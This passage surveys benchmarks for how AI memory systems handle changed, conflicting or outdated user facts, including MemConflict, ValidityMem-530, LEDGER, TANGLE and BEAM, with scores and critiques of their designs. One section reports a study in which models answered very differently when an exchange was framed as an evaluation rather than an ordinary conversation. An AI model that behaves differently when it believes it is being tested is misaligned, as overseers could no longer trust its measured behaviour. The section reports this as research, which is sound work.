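When CUPMEM receives a question, it identifies the assumptions behind it and checks them against its stored memories. It treats archived memories only as history, so it shouldn't recommend a cycle route while the user is still wearing the cast.

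The "unknown" mark suits this kind of evidence well. The system can infer from a broken leg that the user isn't cycling to work, but not how she is getting there. A store that can only keep or replace a value has no good way to record this.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model without it. But the average hides a large difference between probes:

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation |
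|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 |

CUPMEM, which has a step designed to check premises, beats Gemini 3.1 Pro overall because of its score on premise resistance. It does much worse than Gemini on everyday requests, which are closest to how people use an assistant, although its underlying model is also far weaker.

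CUPMEM scores high on the two probes that reward doubt and lower on the one that requires a specific plan, as one would also expect from an agent that archives too much. The benchmark has no scenario in which the old belief survives, so the scores don't measure how many valid memories CUPMEM retired. Its slots also limit it to areas of life that its designers anticipated, and it costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

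### When the agent knows the rule

An agent can fail a propagated conflict by missing the common-sense connection or by making it but not following it through. *MEME* (2026) largely rules out the first cause by stating the connection in the history. According to *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, the benchmark has 100 episodes about personal life and software projects, with made-up values and explicit rules for how one fact depends on another. It asks questions before and after a change.

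In a Cascade task, the agent has to apply a rule to get a new value. For example, a user might say that she takes the train whenever her car is in the garage, and later that the car is in the garage. An Absence task gives no new value, so if a user's parking space comes with her job and she leaves the job, the agent should treat her parking place as unknown.

*MEME*'s conference abstract reports that six memory systems averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, but at least 23% on every task that involved no change. Better prompts, less filler and most stronger models didn't close the gap. Only a file-based agent running Claude Opus 4.7 narrowed it. When the researchers removed the explicit cue from the rules, scores stayed near zero, and even a model given only the correct facts did much worse on Absence.

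The systems rarely carried a change through to the facts that depended on it, even when the history included the dependency, so a lack of common sense doesn't fully explain their failures on propagated conflicts. A low score can also result from failed retrieval rather than failed revision, because the system has to retrieve both the change and the dependency before it can combine them.

### Life events and preferences

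*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a similar way. It simulates 360 users over six months of conversation, with histories averaging 163,000 tokens. In the paper's example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks, but the conversation about her promotion doesn't mention the new preference. The model then chooses among five responses. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference, so the researchers can count stale answers.

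The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only the 9.4% of candidate questions that five models got wrong without the history. Models can score below chance because this filter removes questions whose answers they would guess by default.

Little of the difficulty comes from revision. The models did badly even on unchanged preferences, and their scores on changed ones were only 2.7 points lower on average. Stale answers made up 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Both differences appeared in all 25 models.

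A smaller experiment on 200 questions is more informative. Li and colleagues kept only the conversations that mattered, about 5,300 tokens, and tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

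Removing the filler didn't help, so losing the evidence in a long history wasn't the cause of the failures. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change did help, and a paraphrase that never named the new value worked almost as well, so for at least some questions the models had failed to infer the change. But GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong after being told of the change, and those errors need another explanation. Some of the response options may be unclear, since each model identified the intended preference about 82% of the time when it read one option without any history.

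Unlike Chao and colleagues, the researchers checked whether people could make the inference. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, then picked the new preference from five values. A majority of the annotators chose the intended preference for 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between named preferences rather than full responses, but the result suggests that most of the implied changes are reasonable.

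Searching by similarity is a poor way to find this kind of evidence. BM25 retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking messages at random, because a message about a promotion shares few words with a question about conversation style. An agent instructed to write down changed preferences scored 21.5% with GPT-6 Astra and 42.0% with Gemini 4 Argon, which was worse than reading the same conversations directly. CUPMEM's gains from processing messages in advance may not carry over to this test.

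HorizonBench only partly tests implied changes, because later conversations can express the new preference. In about two thirds of the histories, they express the new preference more often than the old one.

To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about experiences they had planned. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six preferences the person had linked to it moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Only 17.5% of 470 events met this threshold. Planned experiences over two weeks are milder than a broken leg or a new career, but the figure suggests that an assistant should usually keep an old preference after hearing about an event in the user's life. An assistant that did this would lose points on a test made up entirely of changes.

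### The same model in a different conversation

A December 2026 paper on implied preference changes suggests that scores also depend heavily on how the test presents the exchange. The figures below are second-hand, taken from Barlark's summary of the paper, *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026). Barlark is a news site written by an AI model.

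The researchers tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were nearly perfect when a user stated a new preference outright, but scored between 2.2% and 13.3% when an event implied the change. People scored 93.3% on the implied changes. The gap remained on items that the researchers considered strictly unambiguous, where people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%. If those items really were unambiguous, caution about weak evidence like the scorpion doesn't fully explain the models' low scores.

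The paper describes the models' scores as significantly below chance. A model that couldn't interpret the event would guess and score near chance, so such low scores suggest that the models actively chose the old preference. The paper also rules out difficulty with long histories as the cause, and giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem.

They then scored the models' written reasoning without knowing which answer each model had chosen. Models that correctly worked out what the event meant for the user were no more likely to act on it. When one of these models gave a stale answer, it had made the right inference but hadn't used it.

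Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. A gain of that size would lift even the lowest score in the range above 50%. The same model would therefore appear to revise a preference after a life event almost never when tested with the evaluation framing, but more than half the time with the conversational one. The paper explains that the framing determines how much weight the first statement gets. It treats revision as a property of the model and the interaction together rather than of the model alone.

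This complicates the comparison between STALE's probes. For state resolution and premise resistance, an evaluator asks about "the user" and the prompt calls for an accurate answer, while for policy adaptation, the user makes a request and the prompt calls for a direct response. Because the framing changes along with the task, it could account for part of the difference between a model's scores on these probes. Running the same questions in both styles would show how much the framing affects the scores.

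The answer format also affects how often models give outdated answers. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports results from ICF-Bench, which tests whether models follow an explicit reversal of an earlier preference. On 783 questions, accuracy was 69.3% with free-form answers and 70.9% with multiple choice, but the old preference accounted for 82.1% of free-form errors and 29.4% of multiple-choice errors. Outdated answers therefore made up about 25% of all free-form responses and 9% of all multiple-choice responses. A model judge assigned some of the free-form labels, but the difference is large enough to suggest that HorizonBench's multiple-choice format could understate how often an assistant would follow an outdated preference in conversation.

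According to Barlark, the conversational framing also led assistants to override preferences that users had stated explicitly, so some of the 52-point gain may come from a greater readiness to drop old preferences, whether or not they have changed. In a test where only half the items involve a change, a 52-point gain on those items and a 52-point loss on the rest would leave the overall score the same. Barlark doesn't report how often assistants dropped preferences that hadn't changed, and STALE would record only the gain because every scenario in it involves a change.

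## MemConflict and ValidityMem-530, where the newest statement can be the wrong answer

In the explicit conflicts discussed so far, the newer statement is nearly always right, so a last-write-wins agent can pass without weighing evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program passed most of FactConsolidation this way. *TEPA* (2026) reports that the more elaborate memory system it proposes and a plain cache of the newest values both scored 89.0% on the shortest single-hop set.

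Two benchmarks from 2026 include questions for which the newest statement is the wrong answer. MemConflict, from May, includes later statements that are false and preferences that apply only in certain situations. ValidityMem-530, from November, includes questions about the past, facts that expire, and changes that people later reverse.

### Three requirements and three conflicts

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a memory as valid for a question only if it is true at the time the question is about, factually correct and applicable to the situation. Each requirement has a matching type of conflict. In the table, the coffee and milk preferences come from the paper. The other two rows are illustrations that use residence and birthplace, which are on the paper's list of attributes.

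| Conflict | Earlier statement | Later statement | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | She lives in Leeds | She has moved to Bristol | Where does she live? | Bristol |
| Static | She was born in Leeds | She was born in Bristol | Where was she born? | Leeds |
| Conditional | She prefers coffee in the morning | She prefers milk in the evening | When does she prefer coffee? | In the morning |

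Last-write-wins gets the dynamic question right because the user has moved, but it gets the static question wrong because a birthplace doesn't change and the later statement is false. In the conditional case both statements are true, and an agent that replaces coffee with milk loses the coffee entry it needs.

The static label is open to question. An agent that knows birthplaces don't change can infer that one of the statements is false, but not which one. The label comes from a profile created before the conversations. The true value appears first, and a language model then invents a contradictory one for a later session. The construction rules don't require any sign in the conversation that the later value is the mistake. A real user who gives a second birthplace might be correcting a slip, like the woman who typed "pears" and meant "peas". The best response would often be to ask the user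 which is right, but the benchmark treats the earlier value as the correct answer.

MemConflict blocks last-write-wins, but an agent could still get all the dynamic and static questions right with a slightly longer rule: trust the newest statement about things that can change and the first statement about things that can't.

The conditional questions have a different weakness. The example question mentions coffee, and the history includes an uncontradicted statement of when she prefers it. An agent whose memory keeps both entries only has to find that statement, so the question is close to a recall test. A harder version would ask the agent at eight in the evening what drink to make her.

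One way to find such shortcuts is to program them and test how well they perform. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* takes this approach in StateMemBench, a benchmark of 234 scenarios. Its "lazy reader" programs follow simple policies, such as trusting the most recent mention or the most frequent value. A scenario counts as a trap only if at least one of these programs gives a different answer from a full replay of the events. Unlike STALE, StateMemBench also includes control items called "anti-traps", in which the old answer still holds and an agent fails only if it discards that answer too readily.

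Most systems did well on the anti-traps and badly on the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the full history in its context window, answered 14.9% of all questions correctly, and the paper's own system, StateMem, reached 36.3% with the same model. StateMem flags every fact that depends on a changed one, and in the longer scenarios this step lowered its score on the anti-traps by 12.5 points.

### How six memory systems did on MemConflict

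Tao and colleagues simulated 12 users, whose histories average 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens. A model wrote the profiles and conversations, and human experts checked the conversations. In sessions that contain an update, one or two facts about the user change, under rules that prevent implausible jumps. The researchers also placed similar facts about other people, such as a sister's home town, between the two conflicting statements about the user.

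Each user has about 124 questions, of which 91 are dynamic, 17 static and 17 conditional. The system answers each question right after the session that creates the conflict, so the test measures how it handles a new contradiction, but not whether it reverts to the rejected value months later.

The main score is the share of correct answers. The second is the share of questions for which the memory that supports the right answer is among the top three results of the system's search. The third gives 1/log₂(*r* + 1) points when that memory is in position *r*, which is 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The table gives the first two scores as percentages, with correct answers before the slash and successful searches after it.

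| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional | Average of the three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38 / 55 | 44 / 57 | 84 / 89 | 55 / 67 |
| Letta | 40 / 54 | 22 / 42 | 84 / 90 | 49 / 62 |
| A-Mem | 36 / 52 | 26 / 36 | 71 / 81 | 45 / 56 |
| Mem0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 29 | 77 / 82 | 36 / 44 |
| Memobase | 41 / 59 | 42 / 53 | 24 / 30 | 36 / 47 |
| LangMem | 50 / 78 | 19 / 32 | 16 / 20 | 28 / 43 |

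LangMem's scores come closest to what last-write-wins would produce, with the best result on real updates and nearly the worst on everything else. But for at least 28% of the dynamic questions, it retrieved the right memory and still gave a wrong answer, so it wasn't applying the rule reliably.

Most of the systems make more errors because their searches fail than because they choose badly between statements. Mem0's search found the supporting memory for only 20% of the dynamic questions, so its 12% score is weak evidence of how it would choose if it had both statements. Tao and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers gave the superseded value, so readers can't count the failures of revision.

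A right answer can be just as hard to interpret. Memobase answered 42% of the static questions correctly but detected that the history contained a contradiction in only 7% of cases, so it may have kept the first value without registering the second. No system detected more than 25% of the contradictions.

The averages in the last column weight each conflict type equally, although nearly three quarters of the questions are dynamic. If every question counted equally, MemOS would still be first, but its lead over LangMem would shrink from 27 points to 4, with scores of about 45% and 41%. Zhiyu Li, one of the benchmark's developers, works at MemTensor and is also first author of the MemOS paper.

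The researchers then varied one condition at a time. All six systems did worse when the histories were longer and when more sessions separated the conflicting statements, and all did better without the similar facts about other people. These changes affect how easily a system can find the right memory, which again suggests that much of the difficulty is in retrieval.

### A reason to reject the newer statement

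A fairer static test would give the agent some evidence about which statement is false. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) does this by varying the source. In its example, a user says on day 1 that a payment service runs on PostgreSQL 14. On day 3, the agent reads a README file that lists version 12. On day 5, the user mentions version 14 again, and on day 9, a migration log shows version 16.

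Last-write-wins would give the wrong answer, version 12, from day 3 until the user repeats the right one on day 5. LEDGER, the researchers' memory system, ranks users, tool output and code changes as the most trusted sources, followed by documents and then the agent's own guesses. A less trusted source can't replace a value from a more trusted one, so LEDGER keeps version 14 until the log arrives and then switches to 16.

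LEDGER answered 62 of 67 questions of this kind correctly. The same model reading the full history answered 31 correctly, and often relied on a stale document or an earlier guess by the agent instead of the user's statement. Islam and colleagues wrote both the test and the system and built the same ranking into each, so the result shows that a system can follow the ranking, but not that the ranking is correct. They point out that an older statement by the user would override a newer document even if the document were correct.

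### Questions about the past

Vinayaka built ValidityMem-530 to study what happens when an agent filters out memories that it considers invalid. It has 530 questions over 1,936 stored memories, all generated from templates. Each question comes with 9 to 11 candidate memories, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. There are six scenarios:

| Scenario | Questions | What happens in the history |
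|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 40 | A fact has one value |
| Simple replacement | 154 | A newer value replaces an older one |
| Expired interval | 120 | A fact holds only for a limited period |
| Questions about the past | 80 | Half the questions ask about an earlier time and half about the present |
| Reversal | 100 | A value changes and then changes back |
| Implicit conflict | 36 | Someone acts against an earlier statement, as when a vegetarian mentions eating meat |

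One of the questions about the past is "What was Sam's city of residence back in 2024?" Suppose Sam lived in Denver in 2024 and told the agent in 2025 about moving to Chicago. Last-write-wins gives Chicago, which is the current value but the wrong answer. An agent that deleted the Denver entry when the Chicago one arrived can at best say "I don't know", while one that kept both entries with their dates can answer Denver.

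Last-write-wins also fails when a fact expires. If Hiro says he is working remotely until March and never mentions it again, that is still his newest statement on the subject in June, but it no longer applies.

LEDGER's tests include 93 questions about earlier values. When a new value arrives, LEDGER closes the old entry and records the period in which the old value held. It answered 69 of the questions correctly, and the same model reading the full history answered 74. A version of Mem0 that overwrote old entries answered 27 correctly and gave a later value for the earlier date in another 27 cases. Overwriting would be expected to produce that error, but it may not account for the whole gap, because the systems also differ in how they extract and search for facts.

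In Vinayaka's own trial, a newer version of Mem0 got 16 of 17 questions right in the scenario about the past. But half of that scenario's questions are about the present, and the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the new version.

### Changes that someone reverses

As an example of a reversal, suppose Jordan works at Acme, moves to Birch and then returns to Acme. If the question is "What is Jordan's current employer?", the newest statement gives the right answer, so last-write-wins succeeds as long as the agent stored that statement as a new event.

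However, many systems remove duplicates, and the third statement may repeat the first word for word. Vinayaka's rule-based method for labelling memories sorts the statements about a fact by date but does not count an exact repeat as new, so it misses Jordan's return and wrongly treats Birch as current.

A store that deletes old values avoids this problem. It removes Acme when Birch is added, so it records the return to Acme as a new value. But it then deletes Birch too, so it has no record of where Jordan worked in between. And if Jordan had written only "I'm back at my old job", the store would have no record of which job that was.

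Reversals were hard even when the model could read every statement. GPT-4o-mini answered 16 of 34 correctly with all the candidate memories in its prompt, and 30 of 34 once a filter with perfect labels had removed the outdated ones. Mem0 got 4 of 17 right, but it also got only 6 of 17 right in the scenario with no conflict, so some of its errors on reversals probably come from failing to store or find the facts.

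ValidityMem-530 only partly prevents a system from scoring well by always choosing the newest statement. That statement still gives the answer to most questions about unchanged facts, simple replacements and reversals, which together make up 55% of the benchmark. An overall score should therefore come with separate scores for questions about the past and questions about expired facts.

### What a filter gains and what it can lose

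Vinayaka's main experiment gives a model the same candidate memories in different forms. Every memory has a label such as current, superseded, expired or historical. The conditions are:

- **Flat:** the model sees all the memories without labels.
- **Soft-retain:** it sees all the memories, with labels and with the current ones set apart from the others.
- **Hard-drop:** a filter removes the memories labelled superseded or expired, and keeps historical ones only if the question is about the past.

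In the paper's example, a user says "I live in Boston" and a month later "I moved to Austin". The model answers "Boston" when given both statements, but "Austin" when given only the second.

When all the labels were correct, the filter raised all three models' accuracy: GPT-4o-mini's from 60.0% to 77.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55.8% to 76.0% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.3% to 81.7%. Adding headings and bullet points without removing anything made almost no difference. But the flat condition may be a weak baseline, because the example prompt shows the two statements without dates, and dates alone removed most of the errors in Murshed's experiment.

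Real labels contain errors, so Vinayaka repeated the test on 204 questions, 34 from each scenario, replacing a growing share of the labels at random. The filter raised the three models' accuracy by 19 to 23 points with perfect labels but lowered it by about 18 points with the least reliable ones.

A second run compared all three conditions using only GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed from the flat condition's 62.3%.

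| Labels that were correct | Questions whose key memory the filter removed | Hard-drop | Soft-retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89.4% | 5.4% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83.2% | 9.3% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 73.7% | 16.7% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61.2% | 25.5% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 54.7% | 27.9% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

The filter did the most harm in the no-conflict scenario. GPT-4o-mini answered every question there correctly when it had the full set of memories. Filtering with the least reliable labels cut its accuracy to about 71%, because the filter removed facts that nobody had contradicted. The AGM requirement of minimal change is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

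Soft-retain did nearly as badly with poor labels. It never removes anything, so the right memory was always in the prompt, but a wrong label could steer the model away from it. The safety of keeping old facts with validity labels therefore depends on how accurate the labels are. When Vinayaka could not check the labels, the safest choice was to show the memories without them.

### Why a wrong deletion costs more

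The random errors are a mix of false drops, which remove a current fact from the prompt, and false keeps, which leave a stale one in. Vinayaka tested them separately with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 150 questions. At an error rate of 20%, the filter still scored 18.0 points above the flat condition with false keeps, but only 4.7 points above it with false drops. At 40%, it scored 10.7 points above the flat condition with false keeps and 3.3 points below it with false drops.

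The model may still choose correctly after a false keep, because the prompt contains both the stale value and the current one. If a false drop has removed the answer from the prompt, the model can only guess or give no answer.

This changes how sure an agent should be before it drops something. Let *q* be the probability that a memory is the one the question needs, *D* the cost of wrongly dropping it and *K* the cost of wrongly keeping it. Dropping is worthwhile only if

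*q* × *D* < (1 − *q*) × *K*, which means *q* < *K* / (*K* + *D*).

If dropping a needed memory does as much harm as keeping a stale one, the agent should drop any memory that is more likely stale than needed. If dropping a needed memory does, for example, four times as much harm, the agent should drop a memory only when the chance that it is needed is below 20%. The real ratio depends on the fact. Forgetting an allergy could do far more harm than mentioning an old cold. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a memory system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, where a passing cold then replaced it.

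The overall accuracy of the labels is a poor guide to this risk. Vinayaka's rule-based method, which is close to last-write-wins, labelled 81.2% of memories correctly, but filtering by its labels didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. When the labels had random errors at a similar rate, filtering still raised accuracy by about 7 points on the smaller set of questions. Which memories are mislabelled matters more than the overall error rate, and the rule-based method makes many of its errors on reversals, where filtering can help most.

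A developer could instead try the filter on a sample of questions with known answers and use it only if it helps. Vinayaka simulated this by splitting the 204 questions in half. Choosing between filtering and the flat condition at each error rate gave 65.5% accuracy on the second half, compared with 64.1% for always filtering and 56.9% for never filtering. The gain over always filtering is small and requires a sample that resembles the questions users will ask.

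### What synthetic labels leave out

Both benchmarks can grade answers exactly because what counts as true was decided in advance. In real conversations, when people contradict themselves, even a careful reader may not know whether they have changed their mind, made a mistake or meant something narrower. MemConflict's static questions stipulate the answer. Some of the implicit conflicts in ValidityMem-530 do too, even though a vegetarian who mentions eating meat may have lapsed only once.

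The errors in Vinayaka's experiment are artificial too. A real labelling method doesn't fail at random, as the results for the rule-based method show, so the point where filtering starts to do harm will differ between systems. In the first run, that point was about 76% correct labels for GPT-4o-mini, 67% for Haiku and 69% for Sonnet, and Vinayaka warns against using these figures as thresholds.

There is little evidence yet that the filter works outside the benchmark. Vinayaka ran it on FactConsolidation, with a model extracting the relevant facts. On the shortest history, the filter raised GPT-4o-mini's single-hop score from 36% to 80%, but Vinayaka had adjusted the extraction prompt on those same questions. With the prompts fixed and 100 new questions from the 32,000-token history, accuracy rose from 20% to 23%, which could be chance. The model had extracted the necessary evidence for only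 26 of the 100 questions, so the facts needed to answer were usually missing before the filter was applied.

### Keep, mark or delete

These results support keeping superseded facts in the store, but they don't show that the model should see them every time. Hard-drop removes facts from the prompt for one question at a time and leaves the store intact. Vinayaka didn't test permanent deletion, but it would probably do worse, because a mistaken deletion affects every later question about that fact instead of just one.

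For questions about the present, hiding old values from the model (hard-drop) worked at least as well as showing them with labels (soft-retain). Hard-drop scored two or three points higher at every error rate except the highest. Spencer found something similar for questions about past values. With a memory that mentioned the old value within the current entry, such as "lives in Chicago, previously Denver", 79 of 81 answers were correct. With one that showed the old and new versions as separate dated entries, 72 were correct. Spencer attributes the difference to the separate entries showing the model outdated values again. The two memories also differ in other ways, so this is one plausible cause among several.

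Merging entries to save space carries a similar risk to deleting them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store that uses start and end dates to retire old facts and searches only the valid ones. An early version also merged nearly identical facts. Its accuracy fell to 62% on questions about projects and 13% on recall of conversations, because merging had removed details that later questions needed. The published version merges nothing and retires only facts that a newer fact contradicts. The paper includes no test of whether the retired facts help with questions about the past.

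Validity dates can be wrong, too. If a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER dates the change to the day of the message, so it would give the old value for the days between the migration and the message. *MoM* tests only updates that arrive in order, and leaves delayed and backdated reports to future work.

The main reason to actually delete a fact is that the user asks. Islam and colleagues tested deletion requests that described a fact without pointing to the message that contained it. In their set-up, Mem0 had no special handling for such requests, and in 17 cases it repeated the value the user had asked to delete. LEDGER erased the current value and all earlier ones, keeping only a note that something had been deleted, and the value never reached the model again. After a deletion request, "I don't know" is the right answer to a question about the past.

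## TANGLE, BEAM and contradictions with no single right answer

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far require a single answer even when a user's statements conflict and nothing shows which is true, as with the two birthplaces in MemConflict. An agent that guesses between the two values gets half of these questions right on average, while one that asks the user gets none right.

Giving credit for declining to answer weakens the incentive to guess. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) gives this credit in tests with conflicting streams of data about a person, and scores how well an agent judges when to abstain. Two other benchmarks require more than abstaining. Yang, Xu and colleagues released TANGLE in August 2026 in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. It grades how an agent reasons about a conflict and what the agent does next. BEAM, from 2025, includes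 questions that an agent can answer fully only by pointing out a contradiction and asking the user about it.

### Is it a business account?

TANGLE has 541 items about 40 invented people. Each item gives the model a request and a shuffled list of short memories. Eight to eleven are core memories, most of which make up the conflict while one or two give background. The other six are distractors on the same general subject, and they aren't labeled as distractors.

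In one item, Amina, who owns a grocery store, wants "clear confirmation" of whether her main bank account is a business account. Her memories include the following:

- Her accountant believes the account doesn't qualify, because she uses it for both the store and her household.
- The accountant has also given her a printed summary that classifies the account as personal.
- An employee at the bank's branch told her that it already has business benefits.
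- A phone agent told her the same.
- The bank once changed a neighbouring shopkeeper's account status without notice.

Last-write-wins is little help here because the list is shuffled and the memories have no exact dates. More of the bank's employees say "business" than "personal", but the only document supports "personal".

In Yang and colleagues' example, a bad response says the account must be a business account because two representatives confirmed it. A good response sets out both claims and suggests getting the classification in writing. The rubric gives up to four points for each of five abilities, for a maximum of 20. The table applies the rubric to both responses, with some details added to the good one.

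| Ability | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | Names each source and what it claimed | Treats the matter as settled |
| Reasoning about its cause | Compares a printed summary with spoken assurances, and notes that the status may have changed | Counts the representatives |
| Matching confidence to the evidence | Advises against relying on business loan terms yet | States that it is a business account |
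| Asking for what is missing | Suggests requesting a written statement, and explains what to do if it says "personal" | Asks nothing |
| Staying faithful to the memories | Invents nothing | Invents nothing |

The bad response can still earn full marks in the last row, because the two representatives did say what it reports. A response can therefore score 4 out of 20 while missing the conflict completely.

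If the agent already believed that this was a business account, it should give up that belief without adopting the opposite one. AGM theory calls this contraction, and it is the first step of revision under the Levi identity. A rule that always accepts the newest statement can't produce this result.

Amina's request for clear confirmation makes the item easier than it should be, because it hints that the answer is in doubt.

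### Three types of conflict

Amina's case is a source contradiction, in which people or documents disagree. TANGLE has two other types, neither of which requires the memories to contradict each other.

In a context conflict, the right choice depends on something the request leaves out. Greg, a wildfire firefighter, avoids alcohol the night before a shift and drinks moderately when he has the next day off. He asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster but doesn't say whether he works tomorrow. His memories can all be true, and together they support a complete answer, which is that it depends on whether he works the next day.

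In an oscillation conflict, someone keeps switching between behaviours. Ethan, a retired accountant, has made three attempts to log every expense, which lasted about three weeks, two weeks and ten days. Between attempts, he just checks his bank balance once a week. He now asks for a budgeting system simple enough to maintain. The agent is expected to describe this cycle, ask what makes the logging a burden and propose a small experiment.

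Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they call all of these conflicts unresolvable, because in some of them the evidence favours one side. Ethan's history and his request for something simple both favour the weekly check. In another source contradiction, a custody plan that both parents initialled conflicts with an entry in an app that also has the wrong number of children and the wrong address, so the plan is probably right. The rubric partly allows for this, because a response can lean towards one source and still earn three of the four points for confidence if it also recommends checking.

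Five models answered every item, given the curated memories. Two other models scored the answers separately, and the table shows each answering model's average total out of 20.

| Conflict | Items | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 193 | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Source contradiction | 227 | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Oscillation | 121 | 10.81 | 10.14 |

The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored below 15 overall. All five models did worst at asking for missing information. On oscillation conflicts, they averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but only about 0.7 for asking questions, and their average confidence scores ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. They recounted the person's history accurately but still recommended a fixed plan.

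The rubric may explain some of that gap. A response must quantify an oscillation, for example by counting the cycles, to get full marks for noticing it. Ethan might reasonably prefer a short recommendation to a count of his failed attempts.

### The same conflict with and without a memory system

The results above come from what Yang and colleagues call the oracle track, where the model always has the evidence. In the pipeline track, a memory system first has to extract the evidence from dialogues, and the model answers from whatever the system returns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated these dialogues from the same memories, averaging 64.5 sessions and 48,000 tokens per person.

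Suppose a model tells Amina that she has a business account. If the memory system returned only the phone agent's claim, the extraction failed, because the model couldn't see the conflict. If it also returned the accountant's summary, the model failed to reason about the evidence.

The memory systems differed greatly in how often they returned the complete conflict:

| Memory system | Complete conflict returned |
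|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

In the remaining cases, the memory systems returned only some of the conflicting evidence or none of it. Models were worse at noticing and explaining conflicts when they had only part of the evidence. When they had all of it, they did about equally well with each memory system.

Yang and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main bottleneck. That fits A-Mem and MemOS, which lost something in more than half of the cases, but not Letta, which did so in only 8.3%. Even with perfect extraction, the models averaged only about 12.6 out of 20, so an agent that uses Letta probably loses more marks through reasoning than through extraction. The comparison between systems is also imperfect, because the conflicts MemOS preserved may have been the easier ones.

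There is no overall pipeline score to compare with the 12.6. The researchers don't score noticing or reasoning when the memory system has lost the conflict entirely, since that failure isn't the model's. A system could therefore score well on those two abilities while losing many conflicts, so readers need the extraction rates too.

MemOS ranked first on MemConflict but last on TANGLE, possibly because answering a MemConflict question requires only the memory that supports the right answer, while TANGLE requires both sides of the contradiction. A system that is good at choosing the right statement and discarding the other would do well on MemConflict but badly on TANGLE.

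A third track, in which the model reads the whole dialogue, would have been useful. It would show how much of the difficulty comes from the dialogue itself, and each 48,000-token history fits in the context windows of all five models. The distractors alone made a small difference. On 60 items with curated memories, adding six distractors lowered the average total from 13.26 to 12.63 when GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and from 13.35 to 12.48 when Opus did.

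### What BEAM counts as correct

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi et al., 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark with 100 long conversations and 2,000 questions that test ten abilities. Two questions per conversation, 200 in all, test contradiction resolution. One user asks, "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" The user has said they never attended any, but has also mentioned attending a webinar about rental housing in Turkey.

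Neither "yes" nor "no" is the model answer. For full marks, the agent has to do four things:

1. State that the information is contradictory.
2. Mention the claim of never having attended.
3. Mention the webinar.
4. Ask which statement is correct.

A language model marks each requirement as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the average. Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models in three ways: with as much of the history as fit in the context window, with retrieval, and with LIGHT, their own memory system. The table gives the best of these twelve results for each length, as a percentage of the available marks, beside the best results for two other abilities.

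| Length (tokens) | Contradictions | Updated facts | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 80.0 |
| 500,000 | 5.3 | 33.8 | 82.8 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | 41.4 | 77.8 |
| 10 million | 5.0 | 37.5 | 75.0 |

These scores are surprisingly low even for models that never notice a contradiction. An agent that replied only "You said you have never attended one" would meet the second requirement and should earn 25%. Many answers may have been too short to restate either claim, in which case the scores partly reflect answer length.

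Tavakoli and colleagues also examined LIGHT's errors. Sometimes the model received only one side of the contradiction, and sometimes it received both but favoured one because of where or how often it appeared. Retrieving more text helped in some cases. Increasing the number of passages from five to 15 raised LIGHT's score with Qwen2.5-32B from 1.7% to 7.1% at 500,000 tokens, but lowered it from 3.7% to 2.5% at 100,000.

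The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and later systems have done better. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) marks each answer simply right or wrong, and reports results on 70 questions of each type for its own memory system, a version of that system that treats all types of memory alike, and Mem0:

| System | Contradictions | Updated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fortunate Recall | 29 | 33 |
| Fortunate Recall without memory types | 19 | 34 |
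| Mem0 | 5 | 34 |

The three score almost the same on updates but very differently on contradictions. A good update score therefore doesn't show that an agent can recognise when it shouldn't update.

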